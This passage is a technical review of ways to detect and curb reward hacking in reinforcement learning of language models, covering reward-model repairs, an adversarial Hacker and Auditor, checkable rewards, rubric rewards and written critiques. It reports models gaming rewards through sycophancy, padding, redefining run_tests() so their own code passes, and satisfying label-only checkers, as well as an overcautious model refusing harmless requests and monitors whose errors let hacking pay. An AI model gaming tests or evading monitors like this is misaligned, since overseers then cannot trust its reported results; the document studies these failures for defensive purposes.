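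The last layer of a typical reward model computes w · h + b, where h is a list of numbers representing the response, and w and b are learned. If the advantage is the reward minus the group average, it equals w · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average h. The smallest change to w that would bring the advantage to zero has size

Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error in w to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but one is at a distance of 2 from the group average and the other at 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the weights are 0.6 and −1, so training still reinforces the typical response, though less strongly, and suppresses the outlier. Ono and colleagues expect padded or template-like answers to be such outliers. They set ε so that a chosen share of each batch, between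 10% and 50%, gets a negative weight.

In the Reddit task, the policy with 1 billion parameters finished with a win rate of 60.0% under SignCert-PO, compared with 21.0% under the same algorithm without the weights. Much of this difference comes from avoiding the late collapse. At their best points during training, the two methods reached 62.1% and 55.8%, so stopping the unweighted run at its peak would leave it only about six points behind. SignCert-PO had the highest final win rate in five of six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, it scored 66.0%, slightly below the unweighted algorithm and well below a rival method's 78.3%. Its gains shrank as the reward model's training data grew.

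During training the method needs only the reward model's last layer and the policy's responses. But Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method, including their own, by the gold model's win rate. A developer without a trusted reward would have to choose the settings some other way.

The policy trained against the reweighted scores for up to 2,000 steps, so it had a chance to adapt to them. With a KL penalty of only 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without the weights. Δ also measures how fragile a judgement is, not whether it is correct. If the reward model strongly favours a bad habit, small changes to w will not reverse the sign, and the habit will keep most of its reward.

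### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Another repair addresses drift, which occurs because a fixed reward model scores a changing policy. Retraining the whole reward model at every step would take a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues propose R2M, which updates only a small part of the reward model and gives that part a new input, the policy's hidden states. These are the internal numbers the policy computes while it processes a response. In their measurements, responses with similar hidden states in the deeper layers also tended to get similar rewards.

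R2M adds an attention module that picks out relevant parts of the hidden states and combines them with the reward model's own representation of the response. The original representation starts with all the weight. Its share then falls along a cosine curve, reaching one half midway through training, and stops at a set minimum. After each policy update, R2M uses the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as a new preference pair, and trains the attention module and the scoring layer on these pairs. Late in training, the responses in a group become alike and their scores nearly equal, so R2M adds a loss term that spreads the scores out.

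R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under RLOO from 28.4% to 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. Updating the scoring layer without the hidden states gave 31.0%, and replacing them with random noise gave 25.4%, so the hidden states added to the gain from extra training. Answers also became shorter than under plain RLOO, so longer answers do not explain the improvement. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human-preference-style comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

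R2M needs no new labels or trusted reward, but it needs access to the policy's internals and assumes that the reward model's top choice in each group is better than its bottom choice. Huang and colleagues argue that scoring errors average out over many groups. That holds for random errors with a mean of zero. But if the reward model consistently overrates apologies, as in the collapsed run they describe, an apologetic response will often be the top choice, and the update will reinforce the mistake.

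The policy and reward model changed together throughout these runs, so the policy could adapt to each update. The policy moved further from its starting point than under plain RLOO and still did better on the outside benchmarks. This is good evidence that repairing the reward model works in ordinary training, but weaker evidence that it works against deliberate exploits, particularly since the runs started from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhang and colleagues fooled with meaningless text.

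### Removing the features that hacks exploit

If a developer knew which features earned undeserved reward, they could remove those features and keep the rest. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this after training, even when the original reward model is unavailable.

The method starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Training multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so comparing the policy before and after training shows which responses must have received higher rewards. The method trains a new reward model to give the highest score to one response from the trained policy when it is placed among several from the original policy. In tests with known reward models, the reconstructed scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones.

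A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few recognisable features, then breaks the reconstructed reward into parts. Because the last layer is linear, the total score is simply the sum of each feature's contribution. Beigi and colleagues compare these contributions on known hacks with those on ordinary responses:

hacking index = (average contribution on hacks − average on ordinary responses) / standard deviation on ordinary responses.

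The method flags a feature if it adds reward on hacked answers and has an index above 2. If restating the question usually contributes 0.3 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.9 on hacked answers, its index is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 3. In a model that training had made long-winded, the method flagged 22 features, grouped as elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

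The final step retrains the policy with the flagged contributions removed or turned into a penalty. In a test with a known gold reward, the penalty version raised the gold score from 3.52 to 4.38 and cut the gap between proxy and gold scores from 1.86 to 0.41. For an overcautious model, it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. These results suggest that the flagged features had caused much of the damage, since removing them preserved the useful behaviour.

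IR³ requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so a developer has to recognise the hack before the method can find its source. The list of bad features also comes from the old policy's behaviour. During retraining, the policy optimises a corrected but still learned reward, and could learn an exploit that is not in the examples. The experiments measure whether the known hacks decline, which is a weaker test than searching for new ones.

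### Training an adversary to find exploits

A developer can also look for exploits before the main training run. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one language model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. At the same time, they train a small network, the Auditor, to estimate from the reward model's internal activations whether a high-scoring response is genuine. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit, so it has to find exploits that are harder to recognise.

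The Auditor needs examples of both genuine responses and exploits. The genuine examples are preferred responses from human comparisons that also pass a task-specific check. To find exploits, the method selects Hacker responses that score above the human-preferred response but differ from the rejected response in an unusual direction in the reward model's internal space. The step from a rejected response to a preferred one points roughly towards better quality, so a very high score reached by moving in some other direction is suspicious.

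In the main run, the Auditor stays fixed and adjusts the reward:

adjusted reward = reward × (probability that the response is genuine)^γ.

With γ = 2, two responses that both score 0.9 end up far apart if the Auditor gives one a 90% chance of being genuine and the other 20%. Their adjusted rewards are 0.73 and 0.04. (The formula needs scores that are never negative, because multiplying a negative score by a small probability would raise it.)

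The results for Llama-3.1-8B cover agreement with users' mistakes, excessive length, and programs that pass the visible tests by cheating.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that cheat | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

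In the sycophancy test, helpfulness was almost the same as with ordinary training (78.6 against 79.2). The share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. The comparison with retraining matters because both methods used the Hacker's exploits. A retrained reward model still has to express everything in one score, whereas the Auditor can use internal information that the score leaves out. Among responses with similarly high rewards, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21.

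The method requires access to the reward model's internals, a reward model that does not change, and a trustworthy check for the genuine examples. Protection also depends on which exploits the Hacker tried. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced cheating in programs from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on cheating reduced it to 19.6%.

Of the repairs here, this one faced the most direct test against an adaptive opponent, because the Hacker trained specifically to escape detection. But the Auditor is fixed before the main run begins, and as a learned model it may have blind spots that the policy can exploit. Beigi and colleagues argue that training against the Hacker prepares the Auditor for the milder pressure of normal training. Even so, 18.4% of programs still cheat, almost five times the rate before reinforcement learning, so some exploits still go undetected or earn enough reward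 to persist.

### Pooling scores when the model answers

The gentlest form of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. Low reward variance is harmless there, since only the ranking of the candidates matters. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend this approach to an imperfect reward model by adjusting how much to trust both it and the language model:

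probability of choosing y ∝ p(y)^α × e^(β·r(y)).

Here p(y) is the language model's probability for the answer and r(y) is its reward. Raising α favours answers that the language model considers likely, and raising β favours those with high rewards. The same formula extends to several language models and reward models, each with its own weight. The method fits the weights on 200 questions with known answers, and a weight can be negative if a high score usually indicates a wrong answer.

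They tested this on multiple-choice science questions with an artificial reward whose accuracy they could control. The language model alone got 63.4% right when it sampled an answer and 66.1% when it took its most likely one. Choosing answers by the reward alone gave the reward's own accuracy. The fitted combination generally did at least as well as either, and gave the reward less weight as its accuracy fell. When the reward's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the fitted weight became negative and the reward became useful again as evidence against the answers it scored highly.

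Adding more models helps less if they make the same mistakes. For questions with two possible answers and m equally reliable models, Wang and colleagues derive an accuracy of

Φ(√(m / (s²(1 + c(m − 1))))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, s is the spread of each model's scores relative to their mean, and c is the correlation between models. If s = 1, one model is right 84% of the time. Ten independent models together would be right 99.9% of the time, but ten with a correlation of 0.5 would reach only 91%, and no number of them could exceed 92%. This gives a formula for the limit that Eisenstein and colleagues found in ensembles whose members shared errors.

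On school mathematics problems, pooling four small language models raised the accuracy of answers written by Gemma-3-1B from 43.7% to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best selection method without fitted weights. Most of the weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model in the pool, which got 81.5% right on its own. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the candidates, pooling reached 84.3%, about the same as the 84.5% from simpler selection. Fitted weights are therefore most useful when a weak model writes the answers and a stronger one can judge them.

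Collecting two hundred trusted answers takes much less work than judging every rollout, and a developer can refit the weights whenever the models change. But these experiments did not train a policy against the pooled score. The artificial reward made mistakes at a set rate, whereas reinforcement learning steers a policy toward answers that the reward overrates. Weights fitted to the policy's current answers may also be wrong for the answers it learns to write.

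## The case for rewards that can be checked

Every repair in the previous section left a learned score for the policy to optimise. The alternative is to drop that score wherever a program can check the result, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1 to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* cites the risk of hacking and adds that retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute and complicates training.

For mathematics, the model had to write its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For contest programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. The model also earned an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between set markers. Trained with these rewards alone, R1-Zero, the first model in the series, improved its score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

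DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training on preferences could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

### What a check offers, and where laboratories use one

A checker needs no preference data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, lists its other advantages. A program returns the same score every time, almost instantly and at almost no cost, with no second model to run. Developers can also read the program to see what it rewards. When the score matches the goal, there is little to exploit, since the only way to earn the reward for the prime sum is to answer 77. The book advises making a task checkable if at all possible,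 though it acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

Reports from two laboratories follow this division, but both still use learned judgement. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun used rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following. For tasks that have no check, it used a model that compares responses with a fixed reference. It also used a model to check science and mathematics answers, which beat a standard rule-based checker by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and stopped using conventional reward models for the rest. Instead, the policy itself grades those responses against rubrics (lists of marking criteria), and reinforcement learning trains its grading along with its answers.

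A model can check answers better than a rule because rules often reject correct ones. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared checkers on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to match. The strictest rule accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers. The best rule accepted 68.4% of them and no wrong ones. A reward model with a low pass mark accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. Two of the three rule-based checkers rejected a correct list of ten integers written as two separate ranges.

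### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A reward that checks only the final answer accepts any reasoning that reaches it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined how often that reasoning is wrong. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, then collected 680 solutions to 170 problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of error types, and four annotators with substantial training in mathematics checked the solutions and refined the list.

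| Error behind a correct answer | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | "Cancels" the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and declares a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | After confused working, suddenly writes the right value | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes without proof that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
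| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

These errors were common. In a set of 403 correct answers from this model, annotators found flawed reasoning behind 152, or 38%.

In one problem, a point goes through six rounds of moves. Each round reflects it in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, then reflects it in the y-axis. The task is to find the starting point, given that the final point is (−7, −1). The model counted each move as a full round, so it undid only six moves, or two rounds. Its answer was still correct, because two rounds return any point to where it began, and so do six. A check of the final answer alone would give this solution full reward.

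Miracle Steps may come from memorized answers. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for those with other flawed solutions. This suggests that some answers were in the model's original training data and that it jumped to them when its derivation failed. Mang and colleagues claim only a correlation, and the sample is small.

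Larger models made such errors too. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only by flawed reasoning, annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Mang and colleagues chose these problems to expose the fault, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use, and both models date from 2025.

### Rewarding the route as well

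Mang and colleagues' remedy is a process reward, the Rubric Reward Model. For each problem, Gemini-2.5-Pro writes a ten-point rubric that must allow any valid method and require explicit links between steps. Gemini then grades sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model is trained to reproduce the grades. This smaller model's grade replaces the final-answer check when the policy is trained.

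On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed working.

Gemini-2.5-Pro also judged whether the solutions were sound, and its errors affect the headline figure. In a comparison with human annotators, it passed 9 of 304 flawed solutions, or 3%. That rate is low for a single attempt, but the chance of passing at least one flawed solution grows over a thousand attempts. If a policy reached the right answer by bad reasoning 50 times, and each solution had an independent 3% chance of passing, at least one would pass 78% of the time. Human judgements of single solutions show a smaller improvement, with flawed reasoning in 33% of the rubric-trained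 model's correct answers, compared with 38% without rubrics. The counts of error types also leave out solutions to which Gemini gave full marks.

Sound reasoning therefore improved, though probably by less than the largest figures suggest. The improvement also required bringing back a learned score. The Rubric Reward Model stays fixed while the policy changes, and in tests, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

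### Passing the tests without doing the task

Software tests cover only the cases that someone thought to write. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checker can reward a useless program if it runs only tests that the model can see, or treats printed output as proof of success. The paper proposes testing the checker on many unusual responses before training starts, to find out what it wrongly accepts.

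Models also find shortcuts in puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for general rules, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the direction of each train, which satisfies a checker that only compares labels. This shortcut appeared in models trained on checked rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. The two groups differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone does not show that training on checked rewards caused the shortcut.

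A 2025 benchmark tested ways to stop such hacking during training. Qwen3-4B solved LeetCode programming problems, and the prompt mentioned that a function, run_tests(), would evaluate the solution. A response that defined its own run_tests() overwrote the real one and could make any program pass. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. During GRPO training, it learned to exploit the loophole within about 100 steps, and by the end 79% of responses passed only their own tests.

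The benchmark used monitors to flag suspected hacks, then either penalised the flagged responses or left them out of the update. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and exclusion kept it at 0.9%. Both policies also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

Real monitors make mistakes, and when the experimenters made the monitor wrong 10% of the time, one of the three penalty runs still learned to hack. A program that passed earned 3.5 points, and a well-formatted failure earned 0.5. The penalty took 3 points from each hack the monitor caught, so hacking earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. But accuracy was not the only factor. A small classifier that read the policy's internal activations was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet no run penalized using it learned to hack. With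 three runs per setting, these differences are only suggestive.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to hack from its fine-tuning examples. All four interventions brought hacking below 20%, but only two preserved performance on the real task: penalties, and removing the hacks from the examples before reinforcement learning. All four needed some access to the true reward or to labels showing which responses were hacks. The problem also occurs outside code. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned to hack in medical chat and biography tasks without any prompting.

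A supporter of checked rewards can reply that developers can fix a faulty checker. Running the tests where the model's code cannot reach them would close the run_tests() loophole completely, whereas a reward model that overrates long answers has no faulty line of code to correct. This argument is strong for code and arithmetic but weaker when the check captures only part of the goal. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that earlier fixes for gamed instruction checks added a learned reward model or an LLM judge, which requires extra memory and compute.

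### Ranking within the limits of a check

If some learned judgement has to return, the checker can still limit its influence. Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, first uses the checker to divide a group of rollouts into correct and incorrect. A reward model then ranks the rollouts within each part. If r is a rollout's score from the reward model, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores in its part, the rewards are

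incorrect: −α + 2α × (r − min) / (max − min)

correct: (1 − β) + 2β × (r − min) / (max − min).

Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 for the rest. When both are 0.1, every incorrect rollout gets a reward between −0.1 and 0.1, and every correct one gets between 0.9 and 1.1. In the following invented group of five attempts at the prime sum, the reward model scores a wrong attempt highest.

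| Rollout | Reward model score | HERO reward | Advantage, checker alone | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77, clear working | 6 | 1.1 | +1.22 | +1.41 |
| 77, muddled working | 2 | 0.9 | +1.22 | +1.00 |
| 78, tidy and confident | 8 | 0.1 | −0.82 | −0.60 |
| 86, counts 9 as a prime | 3 | 0.0 | −0.82 | −0.80 |
| 90, adds the even numbers | −2 | −0.1 | −0.82 | −1.00 |

Training on the reward model alone would have reinforced the confident answer of 78 most strongly. HERO still makes that answer less probable, and it raises the probability of the clear solution more than that of the muddled one.

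HERO also multiplies the rewards for each problem by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the GRPO formula given earlier, would cancel this weight, so it can affect training only if the training program applies it to the advantages or skips the division. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the weight raised accuracy on easily checked problems from 60.8% to 62.0%.

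They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems of each type and on a mixture. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets with easily checked answers, then on two with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the first group and 47.1% on the second.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
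| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the best average in every case, and also with a second, weaker starting model. On hard-to-check training problems, using the checker alone made the model slightly worse on the easily checked tests, because the checker seldom accepted any answer. Using the reward model alone on such problems could do much more harm. In one run, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% to below 20%, and then to almost zero.

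The separation into two ranges matters more than using both signals. Adding the two rewards, with any of three weightings, reached at most 58.7% on the easily checked tests, about the same as the checker alone. A reward model ten times as large did not clearly improve results either. But HERO needs a fairly accurate checker, since a correct answer that the checker rejects can never get more than α. The experiments also cover only mathematics.

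### What a failed check leaves out

In an all-wrong group, a checker gives every rollout the same reward, which provides no signal. HERO uses the reward model's ranking instead, but in such a group the checker does not limit the reward model's influence. If the example had lacked its two correct rollouts, the remaining rewards would be 0.1, 0 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the advantages would be +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The confident 78 would then get the same advantage as a correct answer gets in the full group under the checker alone. A smaller α would not help, because it would shrink the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor.

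Ranking wrong answers still helped on average. Applying the reward model only to incorrect rollouts raised accuracy on the easily checked tests from 59.4% to 61.4%, a larger gain than from applying it only to correct ones. So the policy can learn from wrong answers, as long as the reward model usually scores the better ones higher.

Even a good ranking does not explain a failure. Neither the checker's 0 nor the reward model's 8 indicates that 1 is not a prime. A failed software test often provides more information, such as the input that broke the program and the correct output, but a pass-or-fail reward reduces all of it to a 0.

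## The case for adding written critiques

Supporters of critiques accept that a good checker's verdict is accurate, but they object that a reward of 0 gives the policy no information about what to change. They think this matters most on problems the policy never solves. A developer can keep the information in a failed test by showing it to the policy as text.

### How much searching a critique could save

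*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an argument about search. Suppose a solution takes L steps, each with S options, and only one sequence of options is right.

| Feedback after each attempt | Order of attempts needed | With S = 10 and L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first error | S × L | 50 |
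| Position of the first error and its correction | L | 5 |

With a bare score, all 99,999 wrong sequences earn the same 0, so the solver can only try sequences one by one. If a critic locates the first error, the solver can fix one step at a time, trying at most ten options for step 1 until the first error moves past it, then doing the same for each later step. If the critic also supplies the correction, each step needs only one repair. A critique that contains only the word "incorrect" leaves the worst case at S^L tries.

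The argument assumes that the critic is correct. A critic that locates the error 90% of the time would do so five times in a row only 59% of the time, and each wrong pointer could send the solver back to change a correct step. Language models also make informed guesses, so critiques can save a great deal of searching only when those guesses are poor. A policy that picks the right option 80% of the time at each step gets all five steps right in about one attempt in three, and for such a policy a bare score is enough.

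### Problems that the policy never solves

Zhang and colleagues tested whether critiques help in that situation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model, with ordinary rewards until its accuracy stopped rising. Increasing the number of training problems from 4,000 to 32,000 brought no significant gain. The trained model still failed all four of its attempts on 29% of the training problems. They then gave the model one of three kinds of feedback on those failed attempts and had it revise them.

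| Feedback | Revisions that were correct | Problems with a correct revision |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 2% | 7% |
| "Incorrect", with the right answer | 2% | 7% |
| Step-by-step critique | 36% | 55% |

The first row shows roughly what a second try alone achieves. Knowing the right answer added nothing, so the model must have lacked a way to reach it. The step-by-step critiques, written by a language model, helped it solve more than half of the problems it had failed, or about 16% of the whole training set, although only 60% of the critiques were valid. However, a detailed critique can supply missing reasoning as well as point out an error, and the test does not separate these two kinds of help.

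### How Critique-GRPO works

Critique-GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, builds such rescues into training. Each update has three steps.

1. The policy writes a group of attempts at a problem. A reward system gives each attempt a critique and a reward of 1 or 0. With step-by-step critiques, the critic's own verdict sets the reward.
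2. If any attempt is correct, the method asks for no refinements. If all of them fail, the policy revises each one after reading the problem, the attempt and the critique. The reward system scores these refinements, and the method keeps a few of them, taking correct ones first.
3. The policy trains on the first attempts and the kept refinements together. Each advantage is the reward minus the mean reward of the whole mixture.

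Suppose all eight attempts at the prime sum fail, and the method keeps one refinement, which gets the correct answer, 77. The mean reward across the nine responses is 1/9, so the refinement has an advantage of +0.89 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.11. Without a correct refinement, every advantage would be zero.

In the third step, the policy is trained on the refinement as a response to the original problem, without the critique, so that it learns to write the corrected solution unaided. But a solution written with help often contains tokens that the policy would seldom choose without it, and those may be the tokens it needs to learn. Critique-GRPO gives them extra weight by replacing the usual probability ratio for each token with p/(p + γ), where p is the token's probability without the critique and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1, for example, a token with a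 probability of 5% gets about two and a half times as much weight in the update as one with a probability of 90%. The method also drops the KL penalty so that the policy can change enough to learn from the refinements.

### What Critique-GRPO adds to GRPO

The paper's headline gains of 15 to 21.6 percentage points for Qwen models are measured against the same models before reinforcement learning, and ordinary GRPO would have provided much of that improvement. The table gives average accuracy over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, with GPT-4o as the critic.

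| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | Gain over starting model | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 32.0% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.2% | 63.8% | 68.3% | 15.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.5% | 24.8% | 29.9% | 7.3 | 5.1 |

The gap narrows further against a stronger baseline. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes sources of bias from the update, reached 42.7% with the first model, 4.4 points below Critique-GRPO. Most of that difference comes from two small competition tests, AMC 2023 (40 problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems). On the other six tests, Critique-GRPO beat Dr. GRPO by an average of only one point.

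Zhang and colleagues made the method's changes to GRPO one at a time, and the largest improvement came from giving more weight to improbable tokens, which raised the average by 3.1 points. Removing the KL penalty added 1.5 points, including a randomly chosen refinement (a corrected solution) added 0.6, and choosing better refinements added 0.7. The weighting depends on having refinements, so critiques deserve some of the credit for its gain, but adding refinements without it achieved little.

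Critique-GRPO averaged 44.6% even when its only critique was the word "incorrect", nearly halfway from Dr. GRPO's average to the full method's. Because that critique raised the average despite rescuing few problems in the diagnostic test, a few extra successes on problems that otherwise yield none may be valuable.

An outside comparison found a smaller advantage for Critique-GRPO. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 problems from the same collection, again with GPT-4o as the critic, and averaged each test score over five runs. GRPO scored 39.6% and Critique-GRPO 42.8%. With a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the scores were 61.2% and 63.7%. A gain of two or three points over GRPO in mathematics and science therefore seems a safer estimate than five or six.

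### Turning revisions into better first attempts

People usually use the model without a critic, so training has to improve the model's first attempts. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious approach of rewarding both the first attempt and the revision after a critique. The model became better at revising, but its first attempts were mostly no better than those of a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

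One of two proposed remedies trains the policy to imitate its own refinements. The policy attempts a problem, reads a critique and writes a second attempt. The update then makes that second attempt more or less probable given only the problem. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model without privileged information learns from the same model with that information.

Whether this works depends on the baseline. Suppose one of eight first attempts at the prime sum is correct, and all eight revisions are correct after the critiques. If the baseline is the average reward of the revisions, it equals 1 and every advantage is zero. This happens more often as the critiques improve. When each revision succeeds with probability 0.95, all eight succeed 66% of the time, so about two-thirds of groups provide no training signal. Song and colleagues instead use the average reward of the first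 attempts, which is 1/8 here, so each correct revision has an advantage of +0.875. The signal then shrinks only as the policy learns to succeed without critiques.

MulFeRL, a method from Li and colleagues, handles the same difficulty differently. When critiques turn an all-wrong group into an all-correct one, it pairs the correct revisions with the earlier failures and trains the policy to favour the revisions. Removing this comparison lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, from 78.7% to 76.1%.

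Imitating refinements has a statistical problem too. The refinements come from a policy that has read the critique, so a strictly correct update would weight each one by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less probable without the critique, the weight is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500, and a few unusual refinements can dominate the update. Song and colleagues omit the weights, which biases the update, but in their tests this made training steadier and gave better results than using weights with limits on their size.

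The second remedy trains the policy to predict the critic's exact words from a problem and an attempt, alongside its usual training on rewards. If a policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, estimating even one component of the update from reward alone takes on the order of a hundred rollouts, whereas every failure comes with a critique to predict. Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict critiques improves the internal representations that the policy also uses to solve problems, and they prove a version of this for an idealised model early in training. A policy trained this way can also write its own critiques when in use, though the improvement from doing so levels off after a few rounds.

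The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Using the critic adds an expense that ordinary GRPO avoids. The table gives the learner's accuracy on first attempts, made without critiques.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Imitating refinements | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 6% | 37% | 35% | 80% | 88% |
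| Binary Matrix | 0% | 13% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Shortest Path | 3% | 39% | 38% | 83% | 91% |
| MATH-500 | 38% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 57% |
| AIME 2024 | 3% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Knights and Knaves is a family of puzzles about who is lying. The gains on it and on Shortest Path are very large, and access to a bigger model alone can't explain them, because GRPO on both attempts used the same critiques. In mathematics, models trained on a collection called DAPO gained only two to four points. Models trained on a different collection gained four to eight points on MATH-500 and less than two on AIME.

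Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the close resemblance between the test puzzles and the training puzzles. They also describe policies that kept making the same mistake, such as declaring every problem impossible. A critique can correct such a mistake quickly, and the correction then applies to every puzzle of the same type. Errors in competition mathematics are more varied, so a correction learned on one problem is less likely to help with the next.

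To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. This made imitating refinements much less effective on both Knights and Knaves and MATH-500. When they applied GRPO to both attempts, however, the replacement made little difference to first attempts at Knights and Knaves. Detailed critiques improved first attempts only when the training method passed their benefit back to those attempts.

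Predicting critiques did less well in Li and colleagues' comparison. It scored 39.1% with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, slightly below GRPO, and 62.8% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 1.5 points above GRPO. The tests covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, so the scores are consistent with the modest mathematics results but don't test the puzzle results.

### A separate signal for every token

Critique-GRPO and the imitation of refinements both need the policy to write a second solution. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid this with a method called SDPO. The policy writes one attempt and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model then reads the feedback and recomputes the probability of each token in the attempt that it has already written. The advantage of a token is

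log(probability with the feedback / probability without it).

Suppose the small model is listing primes and assigns probability 0.60 to starting with 1 and 0.35 to starting with 2. Adding the critique that 1 is not a prime to its context changes these probabilities to 0.10 and 0.85. The advantages are log(0.10/0.60) = −1.79 for the 1 and log(0.85/0.35) = +0.89 for the 2. A token whose probability doesn't change gets an advantage of zero. GRPO would penalise every token in the failed attempt equally, whereas SDPO penalises the 1 specifically and raises the probability of the 2, even though the policy did not write it.

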